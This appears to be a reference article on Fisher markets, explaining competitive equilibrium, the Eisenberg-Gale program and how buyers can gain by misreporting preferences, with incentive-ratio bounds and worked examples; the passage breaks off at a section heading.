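# Strategic price manipulation in Fisher markets

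## Fisher markets and the assumption that nobody influences prices

A Fisher market is an economic model in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods, at prices that bring demand into line with supply. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, trace it to the economist Irving Fisher, who explained it in 1891 with a hydraulic analogy. Researchers have since applied it to fair division, recommender systems and online advertising. Economists studying the model usually assume that every buyer and seller is too small to move a price. When that assumption fails, strategic price manipulation becomes possible. Buyers can shift prices in their favour by misstating their preferences or holding back money, and sellers can do so by holding back goods.

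### The model

A Fisher market has $n$ buyers and $m$ goods. Buyer $i$ has a budget $B_i > 0$. Each good is divisible, like grain or advertising time, and has a supply of one unit. This loses no generality, because we can count 500 litres of something as one unit and rescale the buyers' valuations to match. The quantity of good $j$ that buyer $i$ receives is $x_{ij}$, and the price of good $j$ is $p_j$.

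Money is worth nothing to the buyers once the market closes. *Solving the Arctic Product-Mix Auction* (2026) defines a buyer's utility as depending only on the goods when they fit the budget, and as minus infinity for any bundle that costs more. Buyers therefore want to spend everything. This seems odd for a household but less so for a department in a large organisation. Cole and Tao (2015), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, note that managers in such organisations often get no benefit from unspent funds, and that advertisers mean to use up the budgets they set on online platforms. Sellers want only money, so they put their whole stock on sale.

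Most of the theory uses one family of utility functions, the CES family (constant elasticity of substitution):

$$u_i(x_i) = \Big(\sum_j u_{ij}\, x_{ij}^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,\ \rho \neq 0.$$

The weights $u_{ij} \ge 0$ measure how much buyer $i$ cares about good $j$, and the parameter $\rho$ determines how easily one good substitutes for another. Three cases are common, two of which are limits that need suitably scaled weights.

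- Linear utilities ($\rho = 1$): $u_i = \sum_j u_{ij} x_{ij}$. The goods are perfect substitutes, like Pepsi and Coca-Cola. Someone who likes one twice as much as the other switches once it costs more than twice as much.
- Cobb-Douglas utilities ($\rho \to 0$): $u_i = \prod_j x_{ij}^{u_{ij}}$ with $\sum_j u_{ij} = 1$. Spending shares stay fixed. A household that puts a quarter of its income into food, whether food is cheap or dear, behaves this way.
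- Leontief utilities ($\rho \to -\infty$): $u_i = \min_j x_{ij}/u_{ij}$, over the goods with positive weight. The goods are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and a spare left shoe adds nothing.

For $\rho$ from 0 (Cobb-Douglas utilities) to 1 (linear utilities), inclusive, the goods are weak gross substitutes, meaning that raising one good's price never lowers demand for another. Leontief utilities lack this property. For example, when left shoes become more expensive, people buy fewer right shoes too.

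Prices and quantities form a competitive equilibrium, in the formulation of Brânzei, Chen and colleagues, in *The Fisher Market Game*, when three conditions hold and no good is over-allocated:

1. Each buyer's bundle has the highest utility among all bundles that the buyer can afford at those prices.
2. Each good either sells out or has price zero, so that $\big(\sum_i x_{ij} - 1\big)\, p_j = 0$.
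3. Each buyer spends the whole budget, so that $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = B_i$.

The usual side condition is that at least one buyer wants each good and each buyer wants at least one good. With linear utilities, this implies that every price is positive, every good sells out, and prices add up to the money in the market: $\sum_j p_j = \sum_i B_i$. This identity limits manipulation because, as long as buyers bring all their money and sellers bring all their goods, nobody can lower one price without raising another.

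The bang per buck of good $j$ for buyer $i$ is $u_{ij}/p_j$, the utility buyer $i$ gets from one unit of money spent on it. A buyer with linear utility spends only on goods where this ratio is highest.

### Why one maximisation yields the prices

Demand depends on prices and market-clearing prices depend on demand, so the conditions look circular. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale got round this with a single optimisation problem:

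$$\max \sum_i B_i \log u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every } j, \qquad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

No prices appear in it. They enter as multipliers, the numbers that optimisation theory attaches to constraints. The multiplier $p_j$ on the supply of good $j$ is the rate at which the objective would rise if there were slightly more of that good. Now take linear utilities and hand buyer $i$ a sliver of good $j$. The objective rises at the rate $B_i u_{ij}/u_i$. At the optimum this rate cannot exceed $p_j$, and it must equal $p_j$ for every buyer who actually receives some of the good; otherwise a small transfer between buyers would improve the total. Hence

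$$\frac{u_{ij}}{p_j} \le \frac{u_i}{B_i}, \quad \text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

This is the bang-per-buck rule, with $p_j$ as the price. Multiplying the equality by $p_j x_{ij}$ and summing over goods gives $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = B_i$, so each buyer spends exactly their budget. At least one buyer wants each good, so every multiplier is positive, which means that every supply constraint binds and every good sells out. The solution is therefore a competitive equilibrium, and the same steps in reverse show that every competitive equilibrium solves the program.

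Xu and colleagues motivate the logarithms and budget weights with two invariances. The allocation should not change when all of one buyer's utility weights double, since the buyer's preferences stay the same, or when a buyer is split into two with the same tastes and half the money each. The budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities, or Nash social welfare, satisfies both, and maximising it is the same as maximising $\sum_i B_i \log u_i$.

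There is also a version of the problem in prices alone. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, derive it as the dual, the companion problem whose variables are the multipliers:

$$\min_p \ \sum_j p_j - \sum_i B_i \log\Big(\min_j \frac{p_j}{u_{ij}}\Big).$$

The derivative of this function with respect to $p_j$ is the excess supply of good $j$. Raising the prices of over-demanded goods and lowering the prices of under-demanded ones therefore moves prices downhill on the function, which reaches its minimum at the competitive equilibrium.

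The program works for every utility function that doubles when the whole bundle doubles, which covers the CES family. For Cobb-Douglas utilities it can be solved by hand. The sliver of good $j$ is now worth $B_i u_{ij}/x_{ij}$, and setting this equal to $p_j$ gives $p_j x_{ij} = u_{ij} B_i$: buyer $i$ spends the share $u_{ij}$ of the budget on good $j$ at any prices. Adding up over buyers yields a formula that Brânzei and colleagues credit to Eaves (1985):

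$$p_j = \sum_i u_{ij} B_i, \qquad x_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} B_i}{\sum_k u_{kj} B_k}.$$

Linear markets have no such formula, but their equilibrium prices are unique. The logarithm is strictly concave, so all optimal solutions give each buyer the same utility, and those utilities determine $p_j$ as the largest value of $B_i u_{ij}/u_i$ over the buyers. The quantities can vary, since two buyers with identical tastes may divide two goods in many ways that leave both equally well off. With Leontief utilities, the prices can vary too. If a market for left and right shoes has only one buyer, any split of the budget between the two prices clears the market.

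Every competitive equilibrium here is Pareto efficient, meaning that no reallocation helps one buyer without hurting another. Such a reallocation would raise $\sum_i B_i \log u_i$, which the equilibrium already maximizes. The sum of utilities can still fall far short of its maximum, because reaching it may require giving nearly everything to whoever reports the largest valuations.

Equal budgets also make the allocation fair. Since all buyers face the same prices, each can afford any other's bundle, so nobody prefers another buyer's bundle to their own. Economists call this envy-freeness. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) also lists proportionality, which means that each buyer does at least as well as with a $1/n$ share of every good. Buyers can always afford that share, because the prices of all the goods sum to the $n$ equal budgets combined.

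### Two buyers and two goods

The test case throughout is a small market from *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010). Two buyers have 10 units of money each. Their utilities for the two goods are linear, with weights (10, 3) for buyer 1 and (3, 10) for buyer 2, so each clearly prefers a different good.

If each buyer takes all of their preferred good, both have utility 10. The price of good 1 must then be $B_1 u_{11}/u_1 = 10 \cdot 10/10 = 10$, and by symmetry so must the price of good 2. At these prices, buyer 1 gets a bang per buck of 1 from good 1 and 0.3 from good 2, so buyer 1 spends everything on good 1. Buyer 2 does the reverse. Both goods sell out, and the prices add up to the 20 units of money in the market. Half of each good would give each buyer a utility of only 6.5, and each values the other's bundle at 3 (both figures were calculated for this reference).

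Cobb-Douglas buyers with the same tastes, scaled to weights (10/13, 3/13) and (3/13, 10/13), would also face prices (10, 10). But each would buy 10/13 of their favourite good and 3/13 of the other instead of specialising (calculation made for this reference).

In the linear solution, buyer 1 pays 10 for good 1. With 20 units of money in the market, buyer 2 would start to want that good only if its price fell to about 4.62 and the price of good 2 rose to about 15.38 (calculation made for this reference). This gap is useful only to a buyer who knows that their own demand affects prices, rather than one who takes posted prices as given.

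### How price-taking fails

A price-taker is an agent who treats prices as fixed and ignores their own effect on them. The first condition of competitive equilibrium assumes that buyers are price-takers, since each buyer picks the best bundle at the given prices without considering how demanding a different bundle would change those prices.

The accuracy of this assumption depends on how large each buyer is relative to the market. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, if buyer $i$ shifts the weight on good $j$ by 0.1, the price moves by $0.1 B_i$. With two buyers who have budgets of 10 each and a price of 10, this shift moves the price by 10%. With 1,000 such buyers and two equally popular goods, each price is 5,000 and the same shift moves it by 0.02% (calculations made for this reference).

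A buyer's influence on the price of a good depends on the buyer's share of the spending on that good. Suppose a buyer holds a thousandth of all the money but is the only one who wants good $j$. The formula gives this buyer the entire unit at the price $u_{ij} B_i$, whatever the weight. By reporting half the true weight, the buyer halves the price, still gets the whole unit, and can spend the money saved on other goods. Brânzei and colleagues have to exclude goods that only one buyer wants to prove that a stable outcome exists for Cobb-Douglas buyers.

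Sellers play almost no role in the standard model. Li and Tang (2024), in *Price Competition in Linear Fisher Markets*, observe that reassigning goods among price-taking sellers never changes the equilibrium. They consider the model a good first approximation for large crowds of small traders, but a poor one for online advertising, where a few platforms such as YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok compete for much the same audiences and set their own terms. They also consider it useful when a single benevolent owner wants to divide goods fairly. However, the owner needs to know the buyers' preferences, and if the buyers supply this information, they have a reason to misreport it.

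An agent with some weight in the market can act on prices in five ways:

- Reports. Buyers state utility functions, and an organiser computes the competitive equilibrium of the statements. This is the reporting game. Buyers still enjoy the goods according to their true preferences.
- Bids. In the trading post, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised, each buyer splits a budget over the goods directly. The price of a good is the total money bid on it, and each bidder receives a proportional share.
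- Withheld money. Buyers bring only part of the budget. This pays only if leftover cash is worth something; in the standard model nobody gains by understating a budget. Mehta, Thain and colleagues, in *To Save Or Not To Save*, therefore give each saved unit of money a utility of one, which turns the market into the money-withholding game.
- Withheld goods. A seller offers less than the full stock and lets scarcity raise the price, as in the classic model of competition in quantities by Augustin Cournot.
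- Posted prices. Sellers name prices outright, and some goods may stay unsold. In *Optimal Search Segmentation Mechanisms for Online Platform Markets* (2019), this is the more natural description of sites such as Airbnb.

Each of these turns the market into a game, and the standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only their own choice. Buyers in a competitive equilibrium take prices as given, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they take the other agents' choices as given and account for their own effect on prices. Honest reports in the running example lead to the competitive equilibrium, but they are not a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game, because a false report found by Adsul and colleagues raises buyer 1's payoff from 10 to 11.

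## What one buyer gains by misreporting preferences

### A false report, worked through

Buyer 1 raises its utility from 10 to 11 by reporting weights (5, 15) instead of its true weights (10, 3), pretending to like good 2 three times as much as good 1. Buyer 2 truthfully reports (3, 10). The competitive equilibrium prices for these reports are (5, 15).

At those prices, buyer 1's reported weights give a bang per buck of 1 on either good, so any way of spending all 10 units of money is optimal under those weights. Buyer 2's bang per buck is 0.6 on good 1 and about 0.67 on good 2, so buyer 2 spends all its money on good 2 and now gets only two thirds of the supply. Buyer 1 buys all of good 1 for 5 units of money and the remaining third of good 2 for the other 5. By buyer 1's true weights, this bundle is worth 10 + 1 = 11, while buyer 2's payoff falls from 10 to 20/3.

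By feigning interest in good 2, buyer 1 bids up its price. Buyer 2 still finds good 2 the better deal and keeps spending 10 on it, but gets less of it. Because the two prices must add up to 20, the price of good 1 falls by as much as the price of good 2 rises. It can fall to about 4.62 before buyer 2 wants good 1 too. Buyer 1's gain is modest because the money saved on good 1 goes to good 2, which gives buyer 1 only 0.2 units of utility per unit of money.

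Suppose buyer 1 claims to like good 2 $s$ times as much as good 1. For $s$ between 1 and 10/3 (buyer 2's own ratio), the price of good 2 is $s$ times the price of good 1, and buyer 1's true payoff is $10 + 3(s-1)/(2s)$. The table shows results inside and outside that range. Adsul and colleagues worked out the honest row and the (5, 15) row. The formula and the other rows were calculated for this reference.

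| Buyer 1's report | Prices | Buyer 1's payoff | Buyer 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), honest | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 20) | (6.67, 13.33) | 10.75 | 7.5 |
| (5, 15) | (5, 15) | 11 | 6.67 |
| (3, 10), a copy of buyer 2 | (4.62, 15.38) | 11.05 if ties go to buyer 1 | 6.5 |
| (5, 17) | (4.62, 15.38) | 1.95 | 6.5 |

Buyer 1 does best by copying buyer 2's report. An honest buyer 2 can always afford half of each good, because the prices add up to twice buyer 2's budget, so buyer 2's payoff is at least 6.5. Buyer 1 loses the least by providing that 6.5 entirely in good 2, which means giving up 0.65 of it and keeping goods worth 11.05. But identical reports don't determine which buyer gets good 1, and with the opposite tie-break buyer 1 gets 1.95. Adsul and colleagues prove that a buyer can always avoid this problem by deviating slightly from the tied report, and get a payoff as close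 as desired to that of the best tie-break. Here a report of (3.1, 10) avoids the tie and yields about 11.03.

Overshooting is far worse for buyer 1. If buyer 1 reports (5, 17), the organiser concludes that buyer 1 has the stronger preference for good 2 and gives good 1 to buyer 2.

Cobb-Douglas buyers can also gain by misreporting, though they face no such sudden drop. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two buyers who have half a unit of money each and weights (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4). Honest reports give prices (1/2, 1/2), and buyer 1 gets a quarter of good 1 and three quarters of good 2, with utility 0.570. If buyer 1 reports (1/2, 1/2) instead, the prices become (5/8, 3/8). Buyer 1 was the main source of demand for good 2, so its price falls enough that buyer 1 spends a third less on it and still gets two thirds of it. Buyer 1 spends the difference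 on good 1, and its share of that good rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Utility rises to just under 0.587, a gain of 3%. The best report in this market is (5/12, 7/12), which gains about 3.8% (calculation made for this reference).

### The incentive ratio

Chen, Deng and Zhang introduced a measure of how large such gains can get, first for Leontief markets. The incentive ratio of buyer $i$ is

$$\zeta_i = \sup \ \frac{u_i\big(x_i(u_i', B_i')\big)}{u_i\big(x_i(u_i, B_i)\big)},$$

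where $x_i(\cdot)$ is the bundle buyer $i$ receives given their report and everyone else's. The supremum runs over all utilities and budgets that the other buyers might report, over all false utilities $u_i'$ from the same family, and over all budgets $B_i' \le B_i$. Buyers may hide money but cannot claim money they lack. The true utility function $u_i$ values both bundles. If a false report leads to several equilibria, the numerator takes the one that buyer $i$ likes best, so the measure leans towards the manipulator.

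A ratio of 1 would mean that nobody ever gains by lying. A ratio of 2 means that lying can at most double a buyer's utility, so an honest buyer always gets at least half of what the best lie would bring. In *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016) therefore call truthful reporting a 0.5-approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Why lying can at most double a buyer's utility

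Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 2 whenever the buyers' utilities satisfy weak gross substitutes. In their proof, $(p, x)$ is the equilibrium when buyer 1 is honest, and $(p', x')$ is the equilibrium after buyer 1 misreports while all other reports stay the same.

1. Turn the gain into money. Let $\lambda$ be the utility that one more unit of money would bring buyer 1 at the honest prices. With linear utilities, this is the best bang per buck. Since utility is concave, extra money never buys more than $\lambda$ per unit, so

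$$u_1(x_1') - u_1(x_1) \le \lambda \sum_j p_j\,(x'_{1j} - x_{1j}).$$

Comparing $x_1$ with an empty bundle in the same way gives $\lambda B_1 \le u_1(x_1)$. We still need to find how much more the new bundle costs than the old one at the honest prices.

2. Split the goods into the set $S$, whose prices fell, and the set $T$, whose prices rose or stayed put. Every other buyer now spends at least as much on $S$ as before. To see this, change the prices in two moves. First lower the prices in $S$. By weak gross substitutes, demand for goods in $T$ does not rise, so the buyer spends no more on $T$ and therefore no less on $S$. Then raise the prices in $T$. Demand for goods in $S$ does not fall, and their prices no longer move, so spending on $S$ again does not fall.

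3. Buyer 1 gains nothing on $S$. All goods sell out, so total spending on $S$ equals the sum of its prices, which drops by $D = \sum_{j \in S}(p_j - p'_j)$. The others spend no less than before, so buyer 1's own spending on $S$ drops by at least $D$. At the old prices, buyer 1's new holdings in $S$ would cost what buyer 1 now pays for them plus at most $D$. That is no more than buyer 1 spent on $S$ originally.

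4. On $T$, prices are at least as high as before, so buyer 1's new holdings there would have cost no more at the old prices than they cost now, and buyer 1 now pays at most $B_1$.

The new bundle therefore costs at most $B_1$ more than the old one at the prices under truthful reporting. The buyer's utility gain is at most $\lambda B_1 \le u_1(x_1)$, so $u_1(x_1') \le 2u_1(x_1)$.

In the running market with the report (5, 15), $S$ contains good 1 and $T$ contains good 2. Buyer 1 holds all of good 1 under both the honest report and this one, so step 3 contributes zero. Buyer 1's third of good 2 would have cost 3.33 at the honest price of 10, and $\lambda$ is 1, so the argument bounds the gain by 3.33. The actual gain is 1 because buyer 1 places little value on good 2 (calculation made for this reference). Step 2 concerns only the other buyers, and the manipulator's own utility need only be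 concave, which matters for the counterexample below.

To come close to 2, the manipulator needs a small budget and must care about a good that everyone else barely wants. Chen and colleagues set total money to 1 and give buyer 1 a budget of $\varepsilon$ and weights $(\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon)$. Buyer 2 has the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ and weights $(\varepsilon^2, 1-\varepsilon^2)$. Honest reports lead to prices $(\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon)$. Buyer 1 spends the whole budget on good 1 and has utility $\varepsilon$. If buyer 1 copies buyer 2's report, the prices become $(\varepsilon^2, 1-\varepsilon^2)$. Good 1 now costs almost nothing, and the money left over buys $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of good 2, so the ratio of the new utility to the old is

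$$1 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{2}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, misreporting raises buyer 1's utility from 0.1 to 0.182, and when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it multiplies buyer 1's utility by 1.98 (calculations made for this reference).

For utilities that also scale with the bundle, as CES utilities do, Chen and colleagues sharpen the bound to $2 - B_i$, with total money again set to 1. They group the goods by the factor by which each price changed. Let $a_k$ be what the other buyers honestly spent on group $k$, and $b_k$ what the manipulator spends on it after lying. The extra cost of the new bundle at the old prices is then at most

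$$\sum_k \frac{a_k b_k}{a_k + b_k} \ \le\ \frac{\sum_k a_k \sum_k b_k}{\sum_k (a_k+b_k)} = (1-B_i)\,B_i,$$

where the earlier argument had only $B_i$. A buyer with a large budget already holds much of the supply and has less left to win. What this implies for markets with many buyers comes later.

The refined bound is also tight when budgets are equal. In *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) construct markets with three goods and $n$ equal buyers in which one buyer can raise their utility by a factor arbitrarily close to $2 - 1/n$. With two buyers, the true weights are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If both report honestly, buyer 1 gets all of good 1, for a utility of 2. If buyer 1 instead reports hardly any interest in good 1 and equal interest in the other two, good 1 becomes almost free. Buyer 1 still gets all of it,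 since buyer 2 has no use for it, and can now afford nearly all of good 2 as well. Buyer 1's utility rises to almost 3, a ratio of nearly 1.5. The running market also has two equal buyers but allows a ratio of only 1.105.

Buyers who coordinate their reports can gain more than a buyer acting alone. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the same proof to coalitions of $c$ buyers with equal budgets and linear utilities, and shows that the members' percentage gains add up to at most $100c$. The members therefore cannot all more than double their utility, but one member's utility can rise by a factor approaching $c+1$ while the others are no worse off.

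### Cobb-Douglas and Leontief buyers

For Cobb-Douglas buyers the bound drops to $e^{1/e}$, about 1.445. Write $a_j$ for the manipulator's true weight on good $j$, $a'_j$ for the reported weight and $R_j$ for what the other buyers spend on the good. Since spending shares are fixed, $R_j$ does not respond to the manipulation. By the closed formula, the manipulator's quantity of good $j$ changes by the factor

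$$r_j = \frac{a'_j}{a_j}\cdot\frac{B_i a_j + R_j}{B_i a'_j + R_j}.$$

This exceeds 1 only if $a'_j > a_j$. The second fraction is then below 1, so $r_j a_j \le a'_j$. Over the goods where the manipulator gains, the products $r_j a_j$ therefore add up to at most 1, because the reported weights do. Utility changes by the product of the factors $r_j^{a_j}$. The key inequality is $x^y \le e^{xy/e}$ for all non-negative $x$ and $y$, which holds because $\log x$ never exceeds $x/e$. Applied to each good on which the manipulator gains, it gives

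$$\prod_j r_j^{a_j} \le e^{\frac{1}{e}\sum_j r_j a_j} \le e^{1/e}.$$

The worst case again involves a good that hardly anyone else wants. Buyer 1 has true weight $1/e$ on a good that a much richer buyer 2 also wants, and the rest on a good that buyer 2 almost ignores. By reporting nearly all the weight on the contested good, buyer 1 gets about $e$ times as much of it as under truthful reporting and still keeps almost all of the neglected good for a tiny sum. If the true weight on the contested good is $a$, misreporting this way multiplies buyer 1's utility by about $(1/a)^a$, which peaks at $a = 1/e$. At $a = 1/2$, the factor is 1.414 (calculated for this reference).

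Leontief utilities violate weak gross substitutes, so the proof of the bound of 2 does not carry over, but Chen and colleagues prove the same bound in a different way. In one of their examples, buyer 1 has a budget of 2/3 and needs the goods in proportions (2/3, 1/3), while buyer 2 has a budget of 1/3 and needs them in proportions (1/3, 2/3). Honest reports lead to prices (1, 0) and a utility of 1 for each buyer. If buyer 1 instead reports the proportions (5/9, 4/9), the prices become (0, 1). Buyer 2 needs more of good 2, which is now the only good with a positive price, and can afford only half the previous bundle. Buyer 1's utility rises to 5/4.

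This is also buyer 1's best report, and it follows a general pattern for two buyers. Prices add up to 1, so buyer 2 is worst off when the good they need most has price 1 and the others have price 0. The manipulator works out the bundle that buyer 2 can afford at those prices, then reports preferences in the same proportions as the goods left over.

To cover larger markets, Chen and colleagues first merge all the other buyers into one, in a way that never lowers the incentive ratio. They then delete all but two goods, keeping one that was scarce under honest reports and one that the merged buyer needs most. Again the ratio does not fall, so a market with two buyers and two goods is always at least as manipulable as the original. Let the manipulator need more of good 1 and the rival more of good 2. The ratio is then at most

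$$1 + \frac{u_{21}}{u_{22}}\left(1 - \frac{u_{12}}{u_{11}}\right) < 2,$$

where the $u_{ij}$ are the amounts needed per unit of utility. The example above reaches this limit exactly, at 1 + ½ · ½ = 1.25 (calculation made for this reference). A ratio near 2 requires a rival who needs both goods almost equally and a manipulator who needs almost only good 1. If every buyer needs the same good most, honesty is the best report whatever the others say.

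### Hiding money does not help

If leftover money is worthless to buyers, no buyer gains by understating their budget. For Cobb-Douglas buyers, this follows from the formula, because every quantity $x_{ij}$ rises with the reported budget $B_i$. For Leontief buyers, Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the Eisenberg-Gale program that differ only in the weight on $\log u_1$, which is the full budget in one and a smaller budget in the other. Each program's solution scores at least as high on that program's objective as the other solution does, and adding these two inequalities shows that $u_1$ is never lower under the larger weight. The same argument works for linear utilities if the buyer reports preferences honestly, and the bound of 2 covers buyers who misreport both their preferences and their budget.

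In the running example, if buyer 1 reports preferences truthfully but brings 8 units of cash instead of 10, the prices are (8, 10). Buyer 1 still gets all of good 1 and nothing else, and has 2 units of worthless cash left. Buyer 1 could bring as little as 3 before buyer 2 wanted any of good 1 (calculations made for this reference). Withholding cash makes buyer 1 no better or worse off here, but it would be profitable if buyer 1 valued leftover cash even slightly.

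### Where the bounds break down

The bound of 2 depends on how the other buyers respond to prices. Chen and colleagues show this with a market in which buyer 1 has a tiny budget $\varepsilon$ and values each good at 1/2 per unit. Buyer 2 has the rest of the money and a piecewise-linear utility. Good 2 is very valuable to buyer 2 up to a threshold, and beyond that an extra unit is worth no more than a unit of good 1.

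With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the threshold is 8/9 of a unit, and below it good 2 is worth nine times as much to buyer 2 as good 1. Honest reports give prices (0.5, 0.5) and buyer 1 a utility of 0.2. If buyer 1 instead reports the weights (0.1, 0.9), these become the prices. Reaching the threshold then costs buyer 2 8/9 · 0.9 = 0.8, the entire budget, so buyer 2 buys none of good 1, even though its price has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Buyer 1 gets all of good 1 for 0.1 and a ninth of good 2 with the remaining 0.1, for a total utility of about 0.56 (calculation made for this reference). This is 2.8 times the utility from honest reporting. In general the ratio is at least $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as buyer 1's budget shrinks.

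The proof fails at step 2 because buyer 2 spends less on the good whose price fell. The manipulator's utility is linear throughout, so a buyer with an ordinary utility and very little money can move prices enormously if a richer buyer urgently needs one good.

The other failure occurs in exchange economies, where agents own goods instead of money and their budgets depend on the prices. Polak (2018), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, shows that the ratio is unbounded for linear, Leontief and Cobb-Douglas utilities. The Cobb-Douglas example has two agents who each own the whole supply of one good. Agent 1 wants both goods equally, and agent 2 wants mostly their own good, with a small weight $\varepsilon$ on agent 1's. Under honest reports, agent 1 gets half of good 1 and only $\varepsilon$ of good 2. If agent 1 instead claims to want only good 1, the price of good 2 falls to zero,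 agent 2 has no budget, and agent 1 ends up with everything, so the ratio is $\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$.

The unbounded gains in these examples depend on special features. In the Leontief example, the agent reports its true preferences, and the whole gain comes from comparing a bad equilibrium with a good one of the same market. The linear example has a similar flaw, as Polak concedes, and it also needs an agent who wants nothing at all. The Cobb-Douglas example relies on an agent whose entire wealth can become worthless. If every agent owns some of every good and at least one agent wants each good, Polak recovers the Fisher bound of $e^{1/e}$ for two goods. With more goods, the ratio is at most the number of goods, but it can exceed the Fisher bound, and it reaches about 1.50 in a three-good example. Exchange economies seem to be more manipulable than Fisher markets, but nobody has determined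 by how much.

### Do small ratios make honesty likely?

Chen and colleagues argue that buyers have little incentive to misreport their preferences. The bounds of 2 and 1.445 on the incentive ratio describe the worst case, which they say rarely arises, and a buyer needs complete knowledge of the other buyers' preferences and budgets to reach it. Huang and colleagues regard even a ratio of 2 as a reasonable limit on the incentive to lie, and Bei and colleagues add that finding the best lie takes a lot of computation. Adsul and colleagues studied the linear market and concluded instead that Fisher markets "will rarely be played with true utility functions".

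The bounds alone don't show whether the gain from misreporting is large enough to matter. A theorist who feared an unbounded gain would consider a factor of 2 small, but an advertiser would change a report for 5%. A better question is how much a buyer needs to know to gain by misreporting, which depends on the utilities.

The information argument has some force when utilities are linear. In the running example, the report (5, 15) gains buyer 1 one unit of utility if buyer 2's ratio is above 3. If the ratio is between 1 and 3, buyer 1 loses good 1 and its utility falls by between 7 and 8 units. Buyer 1 therefore has to be right at least seven times in eight to gain on average. The milder report (10, 20) is safer. It gains 0.75 out of a possible 1.05 and backfires only if buyer 2's ratio is below 2 (calculations made for this reference).

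With Cobb-Douglas utilities, the argument is much weaker. Starting from honest reports, moving a small amount $\delta$ of reported weight from good $k$ to good $j$ raises the logarithm of utility by about $\delta\,(x_{ik} - x_{ij})$ (calculation made for this reference). A buyer therefore gains by shifting weight from goods they hold a large share of to goods they hold a small share of. To do this, they need to know only their own allocation from an earlier, honest round, not anybody's preferences. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) finds a similarly mixed result for buyers who divide a budget among sellers. Exact manipulation is impractical for a buyer who learns about the market only by trial, but a profitable deviation is easy to compute when each seller has a single item.

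Chen and colleagues also simulated markets with 10, 20 or 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, using linear, Cobb-Douglas or Leontief utilities and drawing weights and budgets uniformly between 0 and 1. For each market they tried 1,000 random false reports by one buyer and kept the best, repeating this for 100 markets of each size. The largest gain was about 15%, and in some cases no false report helped. This makes huge gains in typical markets less plausible, but it is weak evidence of what a deliberate manipulator could achieve. Random reports ignore the buyer's true preferences, so most leave the buyer worse off, and with 50 goods, 1,000 draws cover few of the possibilities. A buyer who starts from the truth and adjusts one weight at a time would do better. Large gains also arise when one buyer is nearly alone in wanting a good, which is unlikely with uniform weights.

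Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, searched real data for profitable misreports. They studied a relative of the Fisher market in which students with nearly equal budgets of artificial money buy seats in courses, and the algorithm adjusts the budgets slightly to match demand for seats to supply. A hill-climbing program simulated a strategic student by raising or lowering the reported weight on one course at a time and keeping changes that helped. At two of three business schools, it found at most one student who could gain. At the third, with about 500 students, it found 21 who could gain 13.5% on average if they knew everyone else's preferences, and 20 who could gain 7.4% without that knowledge.

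The researchers had worked on the project for over a year without predicting these manipulations, which fits the view that people would miss them. Once the program found them, though, they were simple. In one, under a version of the algorithm with an added fairness rule, a student understates their interest in a course that has unlimited places. They get the place anyway, and the lower ranking improves their odds for a popular course. This resembles the theoretical worst cases, where the buyer understates their interest in a good that nobody else competes for. When the team tightened the fairness rule to ignore such uncontested courses, the program found at most one student per school who could gain, and by no more than 0.04%. These percentages do not transfer to Fisher markets, because seats are indivisible and the manipulations worked through the budget adjustments. The experiment does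 show that people who don't know others' preferences will not necessarily report their own honestly.

An organiser can remove the incentive to lie by withholding part of each buyer's bundle. Bei and colleagues study the Partial Allocation mechanism, which computes the competitive equilibrium for equal budgets and then gives each buyer only a fraction of their bundle. The fraction is the product of the other buyers' utilities divided by what that product would be if this buyer were absent. A buyer's final utility is then proportional to the product of everyone's utilities. The equilibrium maximises this product when the buyer reports honestly, so lying cannot help.

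Every buyer keeps at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of their equilibrium utility, and the rest of the goods go to waste. Intermediate versions with a parameter $c$ between 0 and 1 cap the incentive ratio at $2^{1-c}$ and preserve at least $e^{-c}$ of each buyer's equilibrium utility. In the running example, the fraction is 10/13, so honest buyers get 7.69 each instead of 10. If buyer 1 reported (5, 15), their fraction would fall to 0.51 and they would get 5.64 (calculations made for this reference).

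## What happens when every buyer misreports

The incentive ratio measures what one buyer gains by lying while everyone else's report stays the same. But buyer 2 in the running example has as much reason to lie as buyer 1, and the best lie for each depends on what the other reports. Suppose each copies the other's true weights, so that buyer 1 reports (3, 10) and buyer 2 reports (10, 3). The organiser then gives each buyer the good the other prefers, and both get a utility of 3 instead of 10 (calculation made for this reference).

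To predict the reports, we need the Nash equilibria of the reporting game. In Adsul and colleagues' version for linear utilities, buyer $i$ may report any non-negative weights $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$ that are not all zero. Buyers know each other's true weights and budgets. Only the ratios within a report matter, so (1, 3) and (5, 15) are equivalent.

### Reports that leave a tie

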